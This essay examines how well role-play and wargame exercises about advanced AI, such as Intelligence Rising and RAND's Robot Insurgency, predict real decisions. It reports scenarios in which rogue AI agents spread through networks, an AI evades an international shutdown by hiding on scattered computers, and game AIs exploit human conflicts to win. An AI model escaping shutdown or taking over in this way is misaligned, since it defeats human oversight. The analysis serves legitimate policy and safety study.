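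Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, concludes that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy. But J. Scott Armstrong, the forecasting researcher whose earlier experiments supplied some of Green's data, recommended in *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* that role-players be somewhat similar to the people they represent. The two views are compatible if people's decisions depend mostly on the situation and only partly on their background.

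The Euphrates case fits this. Syria had dammed the river, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both had troops on the border. Students played the negotiators, and 9 out of 10 groups reached the real outcome. They did not know the countries were Iraq and Syria, so they cannot have relied on ideas about how Iraqis or Syrians behave.

Players from anywhere, including Westerners playing China, might correctly predict whether a state that is losing a race will threaten force, because the pressure to do so comes from the situation. The same reasoning does not support the finding that China takes safety seriously, because that depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI, which players cannot work out from their position in the game.

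### Thinking oneself into a role

Experts who have to predict an opponent's decision are often told to put themselves in the opponent's shoes. Green and Armstrong tested this advice on nine conflicts in *Role Thinking* (2011). They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think through how each party would see the conflict and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the university students 33 per cent, hardly better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. When groups of novices played the same roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

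The benefit of role-play therefore seems to come from the interaction between the players. One person can imagine both the nurses' and the managers' positions well and still fail to foresee what happens when the managers refuse an offer and the nurses lose their tempers.

This is a problem for AI exercises because the facilitator has to decide how everyone without a player would respond, from Congress to the European Union, and usually does so by imagining it. In Robot Insurgency, the players had to judge whether China had launched the attack and, if it had not, whether it would cooperate. Nobody played China, so they were imagining a government's reaction, which is the method that scored close to chance. The sessions are better evidence of how a committee argues, because the players did argue with each other.

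Designers who want a reliable guess about an actor's decisions should therefore have at least one person play that role. Green and Armstrong's results are about people, so they are not evidence that a language model would work as well.

### Leaders and everyone else

Even so, students might differ from presidents and ministers in ways that Green's conflicts did not reveal. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer looked for such differences in experiments run on both political elites, such as legislators and officials, and the public. Each experiment gave some participants one version of a question or scenario and others a different version. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of effects and concluded that political scientists had overstated how differently elites make decisions.

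He was comparing effects, and an effect can be the same in two groups that hold different opinions. Suppose 30 per cent of the public would support a military strike, and 50 per cent would after hearing that a rival is close to superhuman AI. Among officials, the figures are 50 and 70 per cent. Anyone who used the public's answers to estimate officials' support for a strike would be 20 points too low, but would get the effect of the news right.

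This is encouraging for questions about leverage, because the other actors' responses are a kind of effect. Ordinary players might show fairly well which way a government would move after a rival's announcement, even if their initial views differ from those of real officials. But a government often has to choose between two options, and those initial views can then determine which one it chooses. For example, if a president needs a 60 per cent majority among advisers before ordering the strike, the news leads to a strike in the group of officials but not in the group drawn from the public.

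Kertzer also examined 12 waves of foreign policy surveys, covering 43 years, in which leaders and the public had answered similar questions. The two groups did disagree, but much of the gap came from demographic differences and less from the leaders' expertise in foreign affairs. Given this finding, a designer who can't recruit officials could at least avoid casting only graduate students.

Neither body of research covers everything that comes with holding office. Kertzer's participants answered questions alone, without staff, intelligence briefings or anyone to bargain with. They could respond to a threat much as the public did and still, in office, know of several options that no member of the public would think of.

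### Why past conflicts may be a poor guide

Role-play was right about 62 per cent of the time in conflicts over pay, water and company investments. There are several reasons to expect it to be less accurate in an exercise about advanced AI.

Green's participants chose from a list of three to six decisions that always included the right answer. An AI exercise has no such list, and the real outcome could be one that no player or designer has thought of. Whoever writes up a past conflict also has some idea of which facts turned out to matter. Green and Armstrong sometimes limited this problem, for example by basing the football case on magazine reports from before the negotiations began. A scenario writer in 2026 has to guess which facts about 2028 will matter.

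The students also knew more about their conflicts than the briefing sheets told them. Most people have dealt with bosses, money and stubborn colleagues, and can draw on that when they play a union negotiator, but nobody has negotiated with a rival whose AI might soon make every weapon obsolete. Armstrong found role-play most effective when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. AI would be a large change, but the conflicts over it would usually involve more than two parties.

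An AI exercise also requires many decisions in a row. Suppose a game has four rounds with one decision each, and players match the real choice 62 per cent of the time regardless of what happened before. They would get all four decisions right about 15 per cent of the time (0.62⁴). With unaided judgement, at 31 per cent a round, the figure would be less than 1 per cent. Role-play may therefore still be much better than unaided judgement, but the sequence it produces will usually include at least one wrong decision.

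Finally, in most of Green's conflicts the outcome was the decision itself, such as the pay rise that the nurses and managers agreed on. In an AI exercise, two presidents can agree to deploy a system, but the outcome then depends on whether the system is safe. That is a fact about the technology, which players can't discover by negotiating, however well they portray the presidents.

This suggests trusting the results of single confrontations more than whole storylines. If ten groups play a chief executive who must decide whether to accept government control in return for protection, and eight accept, that result is worth knowing. The decision resembles the disputes that role-play has a good record of predicting. Green also got better results by combining the groups' forecasts, which gave the right answer in seven of his eight conflicts.

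### When real decision-makers play

When real officials play the roles, inaccurate portrayal is less of a problem. Another benefit might be that the officials act differently when they return to work.

*Intelligence Rising* facilitators report that playing the game changes minds, sometimes a great deal, which they had not expected when they started. Players came to see transformative AI as possible and could discuss it without the embarrassment they might feel in a professional meeting. Many became more modest about strategy after other players ruined their plans. Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the early turns, and about catastrophe by the end. They often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future.

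These are the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. A separate team effort was to study the effect more rigorously, using surveys and interviews. Unsurprisingly, players left expecting faster progress, because the designers had deliberately made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts. Actual progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to those forecasts, so players who believed the game were better informed than those who did not. However, they would have been just as convinced if the game's pace had been wrong.

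Changing players' minds in an exercise also does not necessarily change policy, as one of the best-known games of the Cold War shows. In September 1964, the Pentagon ran a war game called Sigma II-64 to explore what would happen if the United States gradually stepped up the bombing of North Vietnam. The players included McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. Other Americans played the government in Hanoi.

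In the game, North Vietnam kept supporting the war in the South despite the bombing, and the American side was drawn towards sending ground troops. Six months later, the real bombing campaign began and the first US Marine combat units landed. By 1968, more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam. The Americans who played Hanoi had no experience of governing a communist country, but they still anticipated North Vietnam's response.

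Knowledge at Wharton's *Role playing as a forecasting tool* describes a role-play of the bombing by high-ranking officers, without naming the game. It reports that not bombing came out better than limited or full-scale bombing, and that the administration ignored the prediction. But "ignored" is too simple for Sigma II-64, because people who would shape the policy took part. LeMay had long wanted a much heavier campaign, so he could take the failure of gradual bombing in the game as support for his view.

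In a February 1965 memorandum to Johnson, Bundy recommended sustained bombing and put the odds of success between 25 and 75 per cent. He added that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", partly because nobody could then accuse the administration of not having done all it could. A game that predicted failure could not refute this argument, because the argument did not depend on success. Officials who take part in AI exercises may have similar reasons for backing a policy they expect to fail.

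Green describes a similar case in business. In 1999, the New Zealand government split up its remaining electricity generator. Executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations to learn how the new companies would behave. The simulated companies behaved so differently from how the executives thought they should and would that the executives disregarded the results. One of Contact's managers later admitted that the role-play had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

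People retell these two cases because the games were right and the players didn't listen. Games that were wrong, and that officials sensibly disregarded, make less interesting stories, so the two cases are little evidence of how often such games are right. But they show that senior people can produce an accurate forecast through their own decisions in a game and then not believe it.

### Executives who play themselves

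AI companies can match players to roles more closely than the Pentagon did, because a company's actual chief executive can play that role. Four of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games were for AI companies, between May 2021 and May 2023. Curi reported in 2026 that worst-case planning at AI companies includes scenarios for a public revolt.

An executive who plays their own role in such a crisis knows things that no stand-in does, such as who can order a model taken offline, how long it takes, and which customers would sue. The executive also brings prejudices, which are an advantage for prediction. Green cites an experiment by economist Linda Babcock and colleagues in which people read identical papers about a legal dispute. Those told to act for one side estimated a fair judgement differently from those told to act for the other. A neutral player would lack the kind of bias that a real chief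 executive would have in a crisis.

People who play themselves also have a reputation to protect. In a rehearsal, with colleagues watching, an executive can announce without consequence that the company will withdraw its best model at the first sign of danger. In a real crisis, the same decision might cost the company billions of dollars and get the executive fired. A stand-in has less reason to make the company look good, so could occasionally play the role more honestly.

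The rest of the cast matters as much here as in other exercises. If only executives take part, they must imagine how protesters, prosecutors and rival companies would react, and Green and Armstrong's results suggest they will do this badly. They would do better to invite a union organiser or a former prosecutor and let them respond freely. Contact Energy's executives managed without outsiders by playing the competitors themselves, but they then had to believe what they had seen themselves do in those roles.

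Rehearsals of this kind could be the most accurate evidence available about how AI companies would behave in a crisis, but outsiders may never see it. A company that learns from a rehearsal that it would hesitate to shut down a dangerous model has good reasons not to publish the result.

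## What the role instructions tell players to want

Players who play somebody else need instructions or have to guess what that person wants, unlike executives who play themselves. *Intelligence Rising* gives each team conditions for winning, while RAND gives each player a post to represent and no conditions for winning. The AI Futures Project's exercise gives players characters with goals, and some sessions also set how alarmed and how competent those characters are.

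### Conditions for winning

The briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give each team in *Intelligence Rising* two ways to win. A team can raise one of its powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) three points above the next highest and keep it there for a full turn. Or it can safely develop AGI or comprehensive AI services ("CAIS"), a collection of narrower AI systems that together could do much the same work as AGI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anybody develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

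Every team gets the same list, whether it plays the Chinese government or Alphabet. The list can conflict with the slides' other instruction, which is to act as the character might. For example, a president who ends the game with a stable world, no accident and no AGI has done what many voters would ask for but has not won, so the player has to choose between playing the president faithfully and playing to win.

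Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum and attribute several recurring patterns partly to its victory conditions. Companies close to radically transformative AI tended to ignore safety until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting there first.

These attacks made the facilitators more worried about a real war over AI. They think a state would feel justified in attacking if a rival's AI seemed to threaten its existence and no treaty protected its autonomy. That is plausible, but a team in the game has a simpler motive to attack, because it is about to lose. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, so an attack at that point risks defeat for everyone. That risk deters only players who think losing together is worse than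 losing alone, not those who count both as the same loss.

### An office to represent

RAND's light roleplay leaves players' goals much more open, since players need not stick to their post's interests and are not scored. The facilitator also asked them to discuss what the government's objectives should be, so players partly set the goals during the session.

The players' goals depended heavily on who they thought was behind the cyberattack. Smith and colleagues report that if players blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Players considered these responses mutually exclusive.

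The same people, in the same posts, would therefore have treated China as an enemy or a partner depending on one fact. If the designers had told them to outdo China, as the winning conditions of *Intelligence Rising* in effect do, they would have had a reason to resist cooperation regardless of the facts. The RAND sessions are better evidence than such a game that officials would be flexible about cooperating with China, although players who only make recommendations can change course without facing the consequences. The RAND players also asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, which suggests that they took those effects seriously even without being scored on them.

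With light roleplay, there is no way to tell whether a recommendation reflects the interests of the player's department. If the player for the Treasury supports shutting down thousands of networked machines, the player may be following the Treasury's interests or setting them aside. The difference hardly matters for RAND's purpose of finding out what officials would want to know, but it would matter to anyone using the notes to predict which department would win the argument.

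### "Plan A" and "Optimal China"

As Adler describes the AI Futures exercise, participants draw on their professional experience to pursue their characters' goals. Someone playing the president, for example, normally acts roughly as a president would. Two sessions instead made one government much more worried about AI, and much more capable, than the participants expected the real one to be.

The first session followed a scenario similar to "Plan A", in which the American government was the unusual one and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause worked and the humans won easily. In the second session, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one, and it regarded both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as participants expected them to in reality,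 and the AI player drew the AI's goals at random. The AIs won easily.

The name comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project says the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. A game that gives the United States government the qualities the plan needs can test whether the plan would work under such a government, but not how likely such a government is, because the game's designers chose those qualities.

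A pause is not always enough, either. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in which well-known AI thinkers and people with government experience faced an AI that had openly gone rogue. They spent a few months shutting it down internationally and unplugging the servers, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed at the end that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. Their shutdown came after the dangerous system existed, whereas a pause is meant to come before.

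### Why China's alarm bought less

A participant who played in both sessions attributed the difference to the two countries' bargaining positions. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries. In the "Plan A" game, China made a counterproposal to the American deal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

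The countries also faced different outcomes if the talks failed. The United States would win the race but accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would lose the race, so it would agree to almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China asked for a pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried.

As an invented example, let p be the chance that the United States would beat China in a race, and let r be each government's own estimate of the chance that the AIs would take over and leave both countries with nothing. Suppose a pause removes this risk and the two countries divide the benefits of AI between them. The United States gains from signing if its share is larger than p(1 − r), and China gains if its share is larger than (1 − p)(1 − r). In this example, p = 0.9, and r is 0.5 for an alarmed government and 0.05 for an ordinary one.

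| Governments | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed US, ordinary China | 45% | 9.5% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary US, alarmed China | 85.5% | 5% | 9.5% |

Alarm makes a government willing to settle for less. An alarmed United States gives up 40.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary one, which makes a deal easy, while an alarmed China gives up only 4.5 points because it started with so little.

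However, even the second row leaves room for a deal. With any Chinese share from 5 to 14.5 per cent, both sides would be better off than in a race. The other half of China's instructions could rule this out. If China finds American dominance unacceptable and refuses any share below, say, 30 per cent, the two sides' minimum demands add up to more than 100 per cent and no agreement is possible.

"Optimal China" therefore differed from the American role by giving China two fears, an AI takeover and American dominance. A player whose character finds both outcomes unacceptable has no guidance when avoiding one means accepting the other. A China that feared an AI takeover more would sign a bad deal, while one that feared American dominance more would keep racing. A designer who wants to know whether Chinese concern about AI can produce a pause should tell the player which fear is stronger.

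### Whether China could have been bolder

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more aggressively. He agreed its position was rough, but he wanted to play again to see whether China could win by pushing harder for a deal early.

The scenario began about nine months before superintelligence, and each round covered one to three months, so China had time for only three to nine rounds. A government that spends the first two finding out what the others want may have used up most of its chances to act.

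Kokotajlo's objection also shows a limit of this kind of instruction. Most people can act alarmed when told to, but telling a player to be competent doesn't give them any skill. The facilitator can help by ruling that the government's orders work, but the player still has to think of the right orders. If a better player would have found a winning strategy, then China did not play optimally in this game, despite being described as optimal.

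A bolder China might have gained leverage by threatening to cut off Taiwan's exports. At one point in the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new computing power, more important, because each month's production was a larger share of what remained. For example, if the world has 100 units and Taiwan adds 4 a month, it adds 4 per cent. If missiles destroy 75 units, the same 4 units are 16 per cent of the remaining 25. By this measure, China's threat would be four times as powerful.

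So "nothing to offer" may be true of inducements but not of threats. But a threat over Taiwan could easily start a war, and in this game the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. Only further games could show whether boldness would have helped China or the AIs.

### What two games can establish

The two sessions suggest that American concern about AI does more to bring about a pause than Chinese concern does. This would be worth taking seriously even without the games, because the bargaining argument makes it believable. The results add very little support.

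Chance could easily have produced these results. If the humans had a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever government was alarmed, they would still win the first game and lose the second 25 per cent of the time. The AI's goals also came from a separate random draw in each session, and friendlier goals could have saved the humans in "Optimal China" without any treaty.

Even if many repetitions gave the same results, two of the four possible combinations would be missing.

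| | Ordinary China | Alarmed and competent China |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary US** | Not in the pair | AIs won |
| **Alarmed and competent US** | Humans won | Not in the pair |

Measuring how much either government's alarm helped requires games in which neither government is alarmed. Suppose humans win 80 per cent of games when only the United States is alarmed and 50 per cent when only China is. If they also win 50 per cent when neither is alarmed, Chinese alarm made no difference and American alarm added 30 percentage points. If they win only 20 per cent when neither is alarmed, Chinese alarm added 30 points and American alarm added 60. American alarm adds 30 points more than Chinese alarm in both cases, and the first two combinations can show only that difference.

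Choices by the designers and the facilitator also explain part of the outcome. The designers gave the United States its lead in computing power at the start. No player had the role of Brazil, so the facilitator most likely decided that it would refuse to support China. If the facilitator believes that middle-sized countries follow Washington, an American proposal will do well every time the exercise is run.

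A fairer test would run all four combinations several times, with the same people taking turns as the American and Chinese governments and different facilitators deciding how the other countries respond. Each session lasts six hours or more, so even three runs of each combination would take at least 72 hours of play.

### Why no team delayed deployment

*Intelligence Rising* lets players decide how worried their characters are. Yet no team ever accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns.

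This finding is about the last step only. In some games, players were cautious enough to pause AI development before anyone had reached AGI or CAIS. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these pauses gave time to check that the AI was safe and often prevented a catastrophe, though they consider such pauses perhaps less realistic. The most cautious groups may therefore have stopped before the final choice, leaving only the less cautious teams to face it.

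A team that is ready to deploy must weigh deploying now against waiting. Let q be the probability that its AI is safe today, and q′ the probability after another turn of safety research. Let s be the probability that the team still gets its chance next turn because no rival has beaten, robbed or attacked it. Deploying now wins with probability q, and waiting wins with probability s × q′. If q is 0.6 and q′ is 0.9, waiting is better as long as s is above 0.67.

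One reading of the finding, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues favour, is that competition makes s too low. They blame race dynamics for the corners that companies cut near the end of the games. Players had good reason to fear delay. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and it often surprised teams late on. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Real companies could face the same dangers, in which case the finding is a warning about them.

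The victory conditions could produce the same behaviour even without much competition. Under the rules in the slides, players get no credit for a stable world in which nobody has deployed anything. A real company that delays still has its customers and other products, and a real government still has a country to run. In the game, a team that never deploys can win only by dominating in one of the four powers, which is much harder.

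Suppose two teams are about to deploy AIs that each have a 60 per cent chance of being safe. The game checks each AI separately, and one unsafe AI is enough for a bad ending, so if both teams deploy, the chance of a good ending is 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). If one team holds back, the chance rises to 60 per cent, but that team doesn't win. A team that cared only about avoiding the shared defeat would hold back even if it was certain that its rival would deploy. A team that wants to win will deploy unless it thinks surviving without a victory is worth at least 60 per cent as much as winning.

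That calculation leaves out another motive for deploying, the fear of living under the rival's AI. A Chinese or American government could reasonably have that fear, and a team that deployed because of it would again be responding to the competition. To separate the two motives, facilitators would have to ask teams why they deployed.

The approaching end of the game may also matter. A session lasts four to six rounds, so players know roughly when it will finish, and often more than one team reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. With no later turn in which to use a safer system, the value of waiting, s × q′, disappears. The team also won't have to live in the world it leaves behind. If its players see no value in finishing without a winner, they should deploy even when the AI has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe.

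This would explain why players sometimes paused mid-game but never at the end. Competition could also explain it, since rivals are more dangerous when they are also close to finishing. But the rules and the final turn together would probably have stopped nearly every team from delaying, however strong the competition was. The finding is therefore poor evidence that real companies would refuse to delay, though there are other reasons to expect they might refuse.

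Designers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. They could keep the number of rounds secret and see whether teams start to delay when they don't know which turn is the last. They could count a stable world without transformative AI as a win for everyone. Or they could give one team a lead that no rival could close within two turns. If that team still deployed an AI it thought unsafe, competition would be an unlikely reason.

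A real company has no announced last turn, but its executives might behave as if it did. If they believe that the first superintelligence will settle everything after it, they will see little value in acting later. Players who rush on the final turn would then resemble these executives, though for a different reason, since the players know that the session is about to end and the executives would only be guessing.

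## What players may do, how turns run and who rules on the results

In *Intelligence Rising*, teams can attempt almost anything, and the facilitator decides the results using dice and judgement. RAND's players can also recommend whatever they like, but RAND's staff write the second turn before the session.

### A turn of *Intelligence Rising*

The teams negotiate at the start of each turn, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and describes how the world has changed.

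A move includes two policy actions, which players describe in their own words. Four scores help determine what the actions can achieve. Hard power is for military action, soft power is for persuasion and legislation, cyber power is for hacking and defence, and the budget buys talent and strengthens the other scores. Teams spend points on their actions and can win points back when they succeed. In one online game, the player for China spent three points of hard power and seven of cyber power on an attack on Alphabet.

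The other part of the move is research, in which each team assigns its AI talent to projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which technologies have to come before which. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two lanes in the online version, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Research at the fourth and last level leads either to AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues its own goals, or to CAIS.

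Teams gain resources during the game from the technologies they develop. On the sample cards in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a general language model adds a point of talent, a product based on it adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds soft power. A team that does well in research therefore gets more researchers and more political influence. Some uses of AI also cause "concerns", which are harms that the designers defined in advance and that players can try to reduce.

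Teams can keep research or policy actions secret, but at least one of the two policy actions must be public. The facilitator resolves secret actions privately.

The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. If one success is enough, an action with n dice works with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 per cent for one die, 56 per cent for two and 70 per cent for three. The slides do not fix how many successes an action needs. If the facilitator thinks an action is hard and requires two, the chance with three dice falls from 70 to 26 per cent.

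### What these rules do to the actors

The limit of two policy actions per turn forces teams to choose their priorities. Since a turn covers two years, the United States and Alphabet can each take an average of one policy action a year. A real government can negotiate a treaty, sue a company and fund a laboratory in the same month, because different people handle each task. The limit therefore probably reduces states' leverage more than companies'.

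The slides also tell teams to assign all their researchers every turn, so a team that wants to slow down has to find them something harmless to do, such as safety research. This rule would encourage behaviour that Avin and colleagues saw in almost all of their early games, where players went on pursuing more advanced technology even when earlier advances had proved destabilising.

The online game in which China attacked Alphabet shows how much such details can matter. All four teams had agreed to stop most research on AI capabilities. Worried about China's growing cyber power, the American players privately agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons. Alphabet instead began openly working towards AGI. By the time the American players realised this, they had used both their actions. One of them thought only later of ordering the army into Alphabet, which the facilitator might have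 allowed.

China then attacked and went on to dominate the world. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret, but didn't understand how secret moves worked, and by then it was too late to hide the project. The facilitator said afterwards that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep the project secret, but that the move had surprised him.

This game is weak evidence that governments will notice a dangerous project too late, though they may, since real officials are busy and do miss things. The American players were late partly because they had run out of actions, and they had something to notice only because another player misunderstood a rule. Luck also affected the result. The Chinese attack left Alphabet with a single unit of talent for its last attempt at AGI, which failed. If that meant rolling one die and succeeding on a 5 or 6, Alphabet had a one in three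 chance of building AGI.

### Elections, nationalisation and the final roll

Dice rolls determine the US presidential election every second turn, but players can influence the result somewhat. In the online game, public anger at Alphabet's project helped elect a new president.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe extra checks when the American team tries to nationalise a company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nationalisation has a 70 per cent chance of working and that Congress allows it half the time. The American team would then succeed 35 per cent of the time, while a Chinese team with the same dice but no such check would succeed 70 per cent of the time. It is reasonable to assume that China's government can take over a company more easily, but if the exercise's record then shows that China has more control over its companies, that result only reflects the assumption.

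When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a final roll decides whether the system is safe. Safety research earlier in the game improves the odds. In the online game, China chose CAIS, spent years checking its safety before deploying it, and then succeeded on the roll of a ten-sided die. If the odds of success were, say, seven in ten, three in ten games with the same decisions would have ended in catastrophe, so a catastrophic ending doesn't by itself show whether a team was reckless or unlucky.

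Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that facilitators varied slightly in how they resolved nationalisations and decided how safe an advanced AI was. These are two of the rulings that matter most for who can steer the outcome, because they determine what a state can do to a company and whether players benefit from caution.

### RAND's fixed second turn

The "Day After" format has no scores, dice or research. In two hours, players respond to one crisis, learn how it has developed, and respond again. The setting is 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume the world is otherwise much like today's. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four runs. But within a session, the second turn did not depend on what players had recommended in the first.

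*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts a common definition of a war game from the wargaming expert Peter Perla, in which the sequence of events both affects the players' decisions and is affected by them. RAND's format doesn't meet this definition because the players' decisions don't affect events. It is closer to what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, in which players' choices are material for discussion and any outcomes are generally set in advance.

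The players therefore cannot affect the spread of the rogue agents in the game, even if shutting down infected data centres would have stopped the agents in reality.

Players who recommended a shutdown and then hear that the agents have spread could easily conclude that shutdowns don't work, especially as the facilitator asks them at the end to re-evaluate their first response. But the exercise hasn't tested the shutdown, because the second turn would have been the same whatever they had said. A facilitator could prevent this misunderstanding by telling players so.

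The fixed turn does have an advantage for RAND's purpose, because every group faces the same problem and the notetakers can compare what different people find difficult about it. In *Intelligence Rising*, groups rarely face the same fourth turn, and a group may lack a plan because of an unusual crisis it helped to cause.

Players in the Robot Insurgency sessions found many gaps in planning. They wanted a way to shut down only the infected machines, and a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI. They also wanted ways to attack the rogue agents, and their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so officials might have no safe way to coordinate these measures.

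Two groups also discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems needed for the recovery. A government could settle that question in advance, and knowing that experienced people disagree about it is useful.

Such findings are indirect evidence about leverage. If nobody has a way to shut down selected machines, a president cannot choose to do it, so the sessions can rule out options that someone might have assumed a government has. They cannot measure how much difference the remaining options would make. The findings also depend on which capabilities players believed were missing, and a player from the Treasury may not know what the intelligence agencies can do.

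RAND's Two Moonshots scenario has the same structure. It opens with intelligence reports that China has decided on a programme to build AGI, and in the second turn an American company that believes it has reached AGI asks the government for support. Predd and colleagues report that, over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or obstructing China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The sessions therefore show how officials might get from a belief to a recommendation, but not whether an understanding with China would have held, because the company's request comes next whatever the players recommend.

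Smith and colleagues say that future runs may let players trace a cyberattack quickly, or may use a scenario with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing runs with and without such a capability would show whether it changes what players recommend. To test whether it also changes later events in the scenario, RAND would need several versions of the second turn and a rule for which version follows which recommendation. Whoever wrote that rule would decide how much influence the players had over events.

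### An invented example of leverage that comes from the rules

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company in a game can deploy its AI now, with a 1/2 probability that it is safe, or delay and raise that probability to 2/3. Whatever the company does, a rival deploys its own system with a probability of 1/2, and that system is safe with a probability of 1/2. One unsafe system ruins the outcome.

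The rival causes a disaster only if it deploys and its system is unsafe, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the chance that it does no harm is 3/4. If the company deploys now, the chance of a good outcome is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If it delays, the chance is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The company's in-game leverage over the outcome is the difference, 1/8.

After reading a paper that makes safety research look more effective, the designer raises the delayed system's probability of safety to 5/6. The chance of a good outcome after a delay becomes 5/6 × 3/4 = 5/8, and the company's leverage doubles to 1/4.

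| Chance that the delayed system is safe | Good outcome if the company deploys now | Good outcome if it delays | In-game leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 5/6 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 |

The company's players might delay in the same share of sessions as before, and the rival deploys just as often, but a researcher who compared the records of the two versions would find that the company had become twice as powerful. In the first row, where a delay adds nothing to safety, the company has no leverage, although its players have the same choice and may agonise over it for just as long.

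A ruling about the rival can change which choice is better. Suppose the designer leaves the safety of the delayed system at 2/3, but the facilitator decides that the rival will catch up during any delay and then certainly deploy. The chance of a good outcome after a delay falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, below the 3/8 from deploying now. Players would then learn that caution is dangerous, instead of learning that it helps as they would in the original version.

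The real value of a delay is among the most disputed questions in AI safety, so a designer has no established figure to use. Such a game may be most useful for finding out how players behave at a given value, separately from the question of how much their behaviour matters.

### The facilitator's influence

Military wargamers have long worried about adjudication. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that common methods of ruling on a game become unreliable when the problem is new and there is little experience or data to go on. He blames this on assuming that adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are "dominant players", and on treating the players' decisions as the main output of the game. His argument applies well to AI exercises, because nobody has experienced a transition to superhuman AI.

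If a facilitator rules in the first turn that export controls have failed, players will probably not try them again. Someone who reads only a list of the players' decisions could then conclude that governments lose interest in export controls, when the players were reacting to one person's opinion. Designers could avoid this by recording the facilitator's rulings and reasons as carefully as the players' decisions.

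In the online game of *Intelligence Rising*, when the teams believed that their agreement had frozen progress, the facilitator explained that companies without a player would carry on developing AI. Later, China's player had thought only of anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet until the facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone the use of military force. A military strike followed. Both rulings are defensible, but the first made a pause look futile, the second made war a realistic option, and another facilitator could reasonably have said the opposite in either case.

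Three people ran all 43 of the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed. Avin helped run 20, James Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and some games had more than one facilitator. All three had helped design the game, and they wrote the article with a fourth author who had not run any of the games. The three facilitators' doctorates are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, while much of the game concerns relations between great powers. They acknowledge that facilitators who are also designers push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also compared notes between games, so their observations are not independent.

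For example, one of their main insights is that in most games the companies' progress outpaced governments' ability to plan for it and govern it. In the same passage, they explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments take the initiative. The finding therefore mostly shows that players in government roles usually did not take the initiative. That is useful to know, but the speed at which the companies pulled away came from the design.

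Avin and colleagues try to correct for the facilitator's biases with a discussion at the end of each session. The facilitator reveals what was secret, and players record any rulings they disagree with. A player who knows the chip industry can point out that a new factory takes years to build, and the facilitator can get it right next time. But the discussion comes too late for the session just played, in which everyone may have spent three turns reacting to a factory that could not have been built so quickly.

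Players also complain about haste. One person who had played in an AI Futures session and a much shorter, similar game was frustrated by both. This player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies but got whatever the game master had time to improvise. This is hard to avoid, because four teams with two policy actions each produce eight actions a turn. A facilitator with ten minutes to resolve them has 75 seconds for each, without counting the research.

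The problem is worse in larger games. In the preview of *The Endgame*, which had about 40 players, the three representing the public complained for two rounds and then attempted a coup against the US government, but nobody ruled on whether it succeeded.

### Fixed rules

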